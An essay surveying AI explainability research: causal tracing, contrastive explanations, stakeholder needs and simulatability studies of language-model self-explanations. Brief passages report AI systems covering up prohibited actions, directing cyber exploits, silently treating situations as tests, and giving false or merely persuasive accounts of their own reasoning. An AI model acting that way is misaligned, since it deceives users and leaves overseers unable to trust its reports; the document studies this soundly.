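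*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that methods for explaining AI, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

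For 36 + 59, the obvious alternative is the carrying method that Claude described. The *Polymer* test cannot rule it out, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the carrying method would also predict 1998. Swapping in a pair that carries nothing, such as 1 + 2, would distinguish the two accounts. In the original sum, the carrying method would then give 83, whereas an estimate near 92 combined with a last digit of 3 would give 93. The approximate path is still good evidence against carrying, since the carrying method does not use an estimate.

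The negation check would not work on Claude's explanation, because editing the sentence about carrying could not change an answer Claude had already given. The same is true of any reply to "why did you just do that?" To test such a reply, researchers have to change the process it describes.

The result may not apply to other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as a kind of spiral. It proposes that these models add two numbers by combining their spirals into the spiral for the sum.

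### A short account can still be true

A complete causal account of one answer from a neural network would be far too long to read. This seems to be a serious objection to the real-cause view, especially if the explanation must also be brief.

Barez and colleagues avoid the problem by defining faithfulness in terms of causal abstraction. A simple account is a causal abstraction of a network if each part of the account corresponds to something in the network, and changing that thing has the effect the account predicts. The account can leave out everything else.

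In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A simple account is that it first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. If this is right, some of the network's activity should represent Texas, and replacing it with the activity for California should change the answer to Sacramento. The researchers made the replacement, and Claude answered Sacramento. The two-step account omits almost everything the network did, including a shortcut that ran alongside the two steps, but it correctly predicted the result of the change.

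According to Barez and colleagues, the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that an idealised model of this kind may be enough for meaningful understanding. Physics students also learn from idealised models, such as a ball that rolls without friction. A real ball meets friction, but the model still describes how gravity affects it.

By this standard, Claude could have explained its sum faithfully in one sentence: "I estimated a total near 92 and worked out separately that it ended in 5." The explanation that it carried a 1 is just as short and simple, but idealisation does not make it acceptable. Researchers can find and alter activity that corresponds to the estimate and the last digit, but apparently none that corresponds to the carried 1.

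An explanation can therefore be both short and true, but it is harder to produce one quickly. The sentence about the estimate is credible only because researchers traced the network first. Barez and colleagues point out that current tools often need a lot of computing power, do not scale to the largest models and usually work after the event. Someone also has to decide which causes are important enough to keep in an idealised explanation, and they cannot determine this from the network. An engineer investigating why a model named the wrong capital might need to know about shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin, while most users would not.

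### Rudin's case for models that people can read

If nobody can reliably find the real cause of a neural network's decision, one option is to use a different kind of model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models, such as decision trees and short sets of rules, instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards.

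A lender might score applicants by adding and subtracting points according to a one-page list. If an applicant loses 40 points for a late payment, the lender can say so, and the explanation is true because the deduction is part of the calculation. An explanation of a black-box model is a separate, simpler account of the model. It has to differ from the model somewhere, or it would be just as complicated, and the applicant cannot know whether it differs in their own case.

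The main reply is that readable models cannot do everything neural networks can. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* reports that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as incomes and payment records. However, deep neural networks have performed remarkably well on images and language. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for loans but much weaker for chatbots, since no list of points could answer a question about a 50-line script. A lender that chooses a neural network for tabular data should at least have to show that it is more accurate than a readable model.

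Some researchers are trying to make neural networks more readable. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained with far fewer connections, which makes it easier to find the circuit behind a behaviour. These models must be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which is currently impractical. A readable network could still give a false account of itself in words, but researchers would detect the falsehood more easily.

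A different reply is that testing matters more than explanation. In 2018 Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's chief decision scientist, asked an audience to choose between two spaceships. The first had never flown but came with exact equations for how it worked, and the second had made many successful flights, though nobody knew how it flew. Many people would sensibly board the second, but if it crashed, its flight record would not help investigators find out why.

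### The retreat from complete accounts

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which traced the 36 + 59 sum, used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

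Anthropic's team is still interested in real causes. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context drove its decision. These questions are about recent activity, and a partial account can answer them. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

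For this narrower purpose, the team can use tools such as the natural-language autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues applied to the randomNum error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One copy of a language model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

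The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. They also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. That evidence matters to anyone who wants the real cause, because a description can be good enough for reconstruction and still contain errors.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about fuller accounts. It argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because of a misunderstanding. They had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes most of the confusion in one early image model to flaws in its design and to weak tools. With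 ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

The essay is informal and presents its argument as a working hypothesis. It also claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, tracing the cause of a single answer could become much easier, though researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce it.

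## The view that an explanation must suit the person asking

Even if researchers could trace every cause of a model's answer, someone would still have to choose which causes to mention. Some researchers think the choice should depend on who is asking and what puzzles them. The computer scientist Tim Miller made the best-known case for this view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

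### How people explain things to each other

People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "She was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

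Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. They think people also ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that the answer to such a question must give an unbroken chain of causes. But they accept that people typically ask contrastive questions after a surprise, which is probably when most people ask a machine "why did you just do that?"

People also expect an explanation to give only a few selected causes. Miller cites a story of a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but involves more than 20 events and 30 causes. Anyone explaining the accident would mention one or two of these causes, usually something abnormal or something a person did on purpose. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 required oxygen as well as a faulty seal, but people cite the seal because oxygen is present at every launch.

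Explanation is also a kind of conversation, so a good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They explained it differently depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

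Miller's other main finding is that probabilities alone explain little. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Her teacher would have to say why the marks were low, and preferably what went wrong in her own paper.

Some evidence favours complete explanations over short, selected ones. Miller describes a study in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender. Correct but incomplete ones were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. A few well-chosen causes may therefore be enough for someone puzzled by one recommendation but not for someone who wants to learn how the system works.

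### Two contrasts for one wrong answer

Miller's rule for choosing causes, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is that the explainer should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The explainer lists the causes of what happened, crosses out those that the foil shares, and chooses from the rest.

Gemma's wrong range for randomNum(10, 2) shows how much the answer depends on the foil. A programmer might ask, "Why did Gemma get the range wrong here but not when I called the parameters a and b?" Karvonen and colleagues found that this renaming almost eliminated the error. The model, the arithmetic and the rest of the script were the same in both cases, so the programmer can rule them out. Only the names differed, so "the names max and min caused the error" is a good answer.

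Another programmer, who had run the original prompt several times, might ask, "Why did Gemma make the error this time but not last time?" Four of the researchers' 30 runs of the original prompt did not produce the error. The names cannot explain the difference, because they were in the prompt every time. The replies differed by chance, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. A better answer would identify where the wrong replies diverged from the others, such as in the opening words of the summary. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes by editing the prompt, a method that cannot answer this question.

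*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats questions about why an algorithm gave different outputs on different occasions as a separate type. It also notes that people often leave the foil unstated. If a user types only "why did you say that?", the system has to guess the foil or ask for it. Replying that Gemma makes this error 87% of the time would be true but would not answer either programmer's question.

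### How a program generates a contrastive explanation

Winikoff gives a procedure for automatically removing the shared causes when the system is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that acts from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. One example is the agent that fetched its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Its plans form a tree, in which the goal of getting coffee branches into getting kitchen, office or shop coffee. Kitchen coffee requires a staff card, and the goal of getting one branches into fetching the agent's own card or a colleague's.

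1. The program finds the action in the tree and collects the goals above it. It skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
2. It adds the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among the options that remained. This completes the full explanation.
3. It finds the foil in the tree, then the lowest goal that the action and the foil share. For the two cards, this is the goal of getting a staff card, where the agent chose between them.
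4. It removes the factors that belong higher up the tree, since they apply to the foil too. It also removes the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

The table applies these steps to the question "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?"

| Factor in the full explanation | Kept? | Reason |
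|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | No | Either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | This made kitchen coffee possible with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This ruled out office coffee, not a colleague's card |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | The agent made this choice higher up the tree |
| My own card was available | Yes | This applies only to the agent's own card |
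| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Yes | This decided between the two cards |

If the person does not name a foil, the program uses every action the agent might have taken instead as a foil and keeps any factor relevant to at least one. In the coffee example, the explanation then includes all six factors again, because going to the shop is also a possible foil. A plain "why did you just do that?", the question in IEEE 7001, would therefore not reduce the number of factors here.

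### What the tests of contrastive explanations found

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full one grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics system.

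Winikoff then tested whether people benefited. Participants recruited online read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, about 35 per group, after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered the questions on trust inconsistently.

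In one scenario the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation listed its goals of making pancake mix and pancakes, along with its lack of a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentioned only the missing mixer. When participants later compared the two types side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in this scenario and one other. They preferred the full one in two scenarios and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

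A badly chosen foil may explain some of these results. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, but the procedure had removed that fact.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Participants reported better understanding with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios, and they did not rate those explanations as higher in quality.

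More surprisingly, neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence.

These results support choosing a short contrastive explanation over a long full one, but they give little reason to think that either is better than none. The systems in the scenarios behaved properly, so the study could not show whether explanations help people notice a faulty system. It also measured how well participants thought they understood the systems, not how well they actually did. Winikoff cites an earlier study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did help people assign accountability for collisions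 and near misses.

### Different people have different aims

Contrast helps to choose an answer to a question, but people in different positions ask different questions. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 papers and listed 29 aims that explanations are supposed to serve. They divided stakeholders into users, developers, people affected by a system's decisions, organisations that deploy it, and regulators. IEEE 7001 divides them differently. Developers, for example, want to find bugs, while affected people and regulators want to know whether a system is fair.

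According to Langer and colleagues, explanations serve all these aims by improving someone's understanding. This account helps to diagnose why an explanation fails. A rejected loan applicant might not understand an explanation of how the lender's model weighs income, or might understand it fully and still not know whether the decision was fair. Simpler wording would solve only the first problem.

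Most of the papers in the review claimed that explanations served these aims but did not test the claim. Where a paper did not say who had a particular aim, Langer and colleagues decided, mostly by common sense. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers think people want than of what people actually want.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. Everyone considered a chatbot's answer to a simple question about where the Magnetic North Pole is. Each group then considered its own scenario, in which users asked about a headache, policymakers researched transparency rules, and builders chose a model for a product. The table gives the percentage who put each feature among the three most useful.

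| Feature | North Pole (everyone) | Headache (users) | Policy research (policymakers) | Choosing a model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of how the system got the answer | 74% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Confidence in the answer | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| Limits on what to use the system for | 14% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Information about training data | 20% | 22% | 20% | 31% |

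The three groups' general priorities were more alike than Langer and colleagues' list might suggest. When using AI, all three cared most about being able to trust that the output was accurate and about protecting personal data. The task made a large difference, with 12% of users choosing usage limits for the North Pole question and 44% of the same people choosing them for the headache. This suggests that an explanation should suit what someone is trying to do at least as much as the group they belong to.

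The groups differed more in whether they thought they were getting what they needed. Among users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Smith and colleagues also subtracted the percentage of people who said a feature was available from the feature's importance rating on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points for users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers. These gaps are rough because they combine two different kinds of measurement, and some users may not have found features that their chatbot already had. The participants came from an online panel and the researchers' own contacts, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa.

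Sometimes people do not want to know how a system works. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) held two workshops with 32 people about an imaginary smart home that opened its owner's windows, bought things for him and sent his car away for recycling. One participant observed that people already live with gas boilers they don't understand. The participants wanted to know the system's "agenda" and the "business model" behind it. For instance, if it bought a spare part for the washing machine, they wanted to know whether the supplier was the best one for the owner or for the manufacturer.

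The participants also wanted the system to make its motives and reasons clear as it acted, not just explain its actions afterwards. Most of them were university staff who had come for a free lunch, and the rest were attending a technology festival, so other households might have different concerns. But their question about the supplier is reasonable, and an account of the software's calculations could easily leave it unanswered.

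### Whether this view rewards persuasion

An explanation can suit its audience and still be false, so critics could object that this view rewards systems for being persuasive. Some of Miller's remarks support the objection. He writes that when the goal is trust, persuading someone that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause. He also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it gets the person to act in a positive way.

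People can prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. Miller describes an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which a patient's symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Participants tended to choose the single disease, even when the stated frequency of each disease made the combination more likely. People sometimes even accept explanations with no real content. A system that learned to give the explanations people liked best could easily learn to give simple but false ones.

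The usual reply is that an explanation has to be true, but truth is not enough. Miller points out that the faulty seal explains the Challenger explosion better than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", even though the oxygen was certainly present and the seal is only a likely cause. He also adopts the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which tell speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. On this account, the listener's needs determine which true causes to mention but never justify adding a false one.

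This reply works when the explainer knows the causes. A BDI agent can leave out four of its six reasons for fetching its own card, and the two it gives will still be true. But Miller assumes that any system explaining its own decisions is certain of their causes, which is not true of a language model. If Gemma gave the excuse about not wanting to criticise the user's code, it would break Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence, and the user could not tell.

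Miller's definition of truth weakens the reply further. In a footnote, he applies the term "truth condition" to facts that are "either true or considered likely by the explainee", the person who receives the explanation. Gemma's excuse would then meet the condition for any user who considered it likely. When nobody can check an explanation, it only has to seem likely, in practice, to meet this condition.

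In the survey by Smith and colleagues, for example, 74% of participants chose an explanation for the North Pole answer that claimed the chatbot had reviewed several sources and picked the one with the strongest scientific consensus. A chatbot could write this without having reviewed anything. The explanation's popularity shows that people want to know where an answer came from, but the participants could not have told whether it was true.

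Even if explanations had to be strictly true, they could still be one-sided in the causes they mention. Donald's smart home could give the true explanation that it bought a new part because the old one had broken, and leave out that the manufacturer benefited from the choice of supplier. Donald would be unlikely to discover this without seeing the contract between the companies.

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff describes how to check that explanations are authentic and honest as an open problem, and suggests keeping tamper-proof records. Such records should help with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because they can include its beliefs and choices. A similar record for Gemma would preserve the prompt and the reply but not the reason for an error.

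Contrastive explanations have the advantage of naming a difference that someone can test. A programmer who is told that the names max and min caused the error can change them and run the prompt again. But a person refused a loan usually cannot rerun the lender's software with a different income, so they have to trust the lender's explanation.

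## The view that an explanation must help someone predict or act

A third view judges an explanation by what its recipient can do with it. This avoids two problems: researchers often cannot establish the true cause of a model's answer, and an explanation that people like may be false. By this standard, "the names max and min misled Gemma" is a good explanation of the randomNum error if it lets a programmer predict when Gemma will repeat the error, or shows what to change to prevent it.

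Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted experiments to replace the attitude that "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, for example, or every form of discrimination a lender should avoid. The best test of an explanation is therefore whether it improves the work it is meant to support, such as doctors' diagnoses. Experiments with doctors are expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed simpler tests that anyone can take, two of which measure simulatability.

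### Predicting new cases and edited ones

In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the output for one input and considers changes to that input. In a forward test of Gemma, a programmer might read an unfamiliar script and predict whether Gemma will describe it correctly. In a counterfactual test, the programmer might read the original script with max renamed to "a" and predict whether the error will persist. Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test was harder because the person had to say what change would produce a particular output.

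Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict how ready-made edits to an input would affect a model's output. They tested explanations of two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Trained undergraduates made 2,166 predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The networks were wrong on half of the test examples, so students could not score well just by giving the correct answer.

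Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped students predict better. LIME, a feature attribution method, raised students' accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points. A method that compared each input with a similar known example raised their accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so one of the two results could easily be due to chance. They also found no evidence that students predicted better with the explanations they rated more highly.

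In one example, the network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. According to one explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for this rating. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and also changed "rich" and "human", and the network rated it negative. The explanation didn't indicate how the network would rate a review without "bittersweet", and only 7 of the 13 predictions students made with the various explanations were correct.

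An explanation can also help someone predict an output by revealing it. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by explaining one set of examples and testing students on another. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a score that controls for this leakage.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to explanations written by language models. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They call the share of such expectations that prove correct the explanation's precision. They separately measure its generality, the variety of questions it lets a reader answer.

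In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes/no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations.

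These percentages do not show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict GPT-4's answers without them. *ALMANACS* (2023) made that comparison in an automated test of four explanation methods on two language models, and found that on average none of the methods improved prediction.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the benefit directly. A predictor sees a question, a model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. It does this once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The paper defines two scores:

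```
simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)
```

Suppose a predictor gets 70 out of 100 related questions right without explanations and 79 right with them. The simulatability gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The predictor made 30 errors without explanations, so the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. A better predictor that improves from 90 to 93 gains 3 points, but its normalised gain is also 30%.

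A normalised gain of 100% means that explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative gain means that they made it less accurate. Both scores are net figures, so the improvement from 70 to 79 could mean that explanations corrected 15 predictions and made 6 others wrong.

### What the February study found

The researchers tested 18 language models on seven datasets. Six contained records about people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their jobs, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. Each model gave yes/no or either/or answers and explained them. For the six datasets of records, the related question was usually another real record that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. This avoided the odd wording of Hase and Bansal's edited film reviews. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of questions.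 Five language models, four of them among the 18 tested, acted as predictors.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with simulatability gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
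| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 7.5 | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 9.3 | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |

Model size had mixed effects. Normalised gain rose with every increase in size among the six Qwen models, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that very small models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability.

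*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a test closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original one and found a clearer benefit from model size. Models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded more often. A prompt that guided them with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less likely to change the answer.

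The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. The average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where all four Gemma models had negative scores. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men.

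In about 6% to 15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. That may overstate the harm, since their count includes any cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

### People gained much less than the models did

Unlike the February study, one published a month earlier had human participants, and its results were less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, a "robot's" answer to it and a follow-up question. The robot was GPT-4. Volunteers guessed its answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then did both again while viewing the robot's explanation. Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups, some written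 by language models and others made with fixed types of edits, such as changing "all" to "some".

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. This is only about 15 extra correct predictions in 700 and could be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38, which could leave them worse off if they acted on their predictions.

The volunteers' written comments help explain the small improvement. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. For example, one volunteer noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

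Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. Unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, so some of this improvement may come from the models guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model's yes/no prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their task was to judge what an explanation logically implied. The newer result is a good reason not to treat the February gains as an estimate of how much people would benefit.

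### Written reasoning compared with highlighted text

Hong and Roth's second study of 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations from different sources. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage could not answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions.

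Some of the explanations came from a feature attribution method, which altered parts of the passage to find which ones influenced the answer. Hong and Roth put the results into words with fixed templates, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also tried a version that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten more fluently. The models wrote the remaining explanations themselves, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a short justification after it.

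| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Short justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted a whole sentence helped far more than a fluent rewrite. Single words helped little, probably because they gave too little context. Fluent wording therefore does not reliably indicate that an explanation will be useful.

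The large gains from chain of thought may partly come from information about the passage. In one case, the chain of thought included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini had to predict the model's answer to a question about when that office was founded, so the explanation nearly gave away the model's reply that there was no answer. One model's chain of thought also helped GPT-5-mini predict other models' answers. Llama's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

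Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate the original models, with and without explanations in the training data. Chain of thought was the only type of explanation that consistently helped the students, so its benefit probably goes beyond revealing the answers.

Results for chain of thought differ between the studies. It was by far the best type of explanation in the June study, but in the January study it did no better than an explanation written after the answer. In the February study, explanations written for users led to better predictions than the Qwen models' chains of thought. The researchers suggest that length was one reason, since the chains of thought averaged 722 words and the user-facing explanations 135. The June task may also have favoured reasoning that quoted the passage, because both questions in each pair were about the same text. No single ranking of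 explanation types is likely to hold for every task.

All three studies also used questions with short answers. When Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, ordinary models' explanations did not help predictors.

### Judging explanations by the actions they support

Prediction is useful only if it helps someone do something. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on neural networks by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, applies this idea to self-explanations and argues that they are highly plausible and can be highly actionable, even though their faithfulness is questionable.

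The paper suggests three uses for language models. A model could translate a technical explanation, such as a set of attribution scores, into words that a non-expert understands. It could give a doctor arguments for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could give a group competing arguments to discuss. Researchers could test the second use by comparing the speed and accuracy of decisions with and without the arguments, and by counting how often people overrule good advice.

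One argument for this view is that tests of faithfulness work badly on language models. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Removing a comma can also change the answer. And a model may still call a review positive after researchers delete every positive word, because it can answer from what it learned in training.

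These are good reasons to run each test many times and to use realistic edits, but weaker reasons to give up on faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses per prompt, which was enough to show that renaming two parameters made a large difference. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also estimates how much randomness limited its scores. A predictor that always picked a model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gain was about 35% for both, so randomness explains only about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

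The opinion paper also requires faithfulness. It says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability should complement faithfulness. Its position is therefore less distinctive than it first appears, since an explanation would have to pass the difficult test of faithfulness as well as the practical one. The faithfulness requirement also seems too strict for the paper's own example of the doctor, who can check arguments for a diagnosis against the patient even if those arguments did not influence the model.

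### Can a false explanation predict well?

An explanation can lead to correct predictions even if it misdescribes the mechanism. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, as on a slide rule, can reproduce human multiplication, but most people do not multiply that way.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 has the same problem. Claude said it carried the 1, which would lead anyone to predict its actual answer, 95. But the simulatability gain would be about zero, because anyone who knew that Claude could add would predict 95 without an explanation. The true account, that Claude estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, would also have a gain of about zero. The two accounts would lead to different predictions only about Claude's mistakes. For instance,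 an answer of 105 would fit a poor estimate much better than a forgotten carry.

Supporters of the predictive view can reply that researchers should test explanations on more varied cases, especially ones where the system fails. A false explanation is less likely to keep predicting correctly as the cases become more varied. This reply is sensible, but existing tests are not varied enough for researchers to rely on it.

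The February study provides evidence that a prediction test can differ greatly from a test of mechanism. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitute could not draw on the first model's internal process, yet it provided around nine-tenths of the original explanation's benefit. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes; for the Gemma models, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%.

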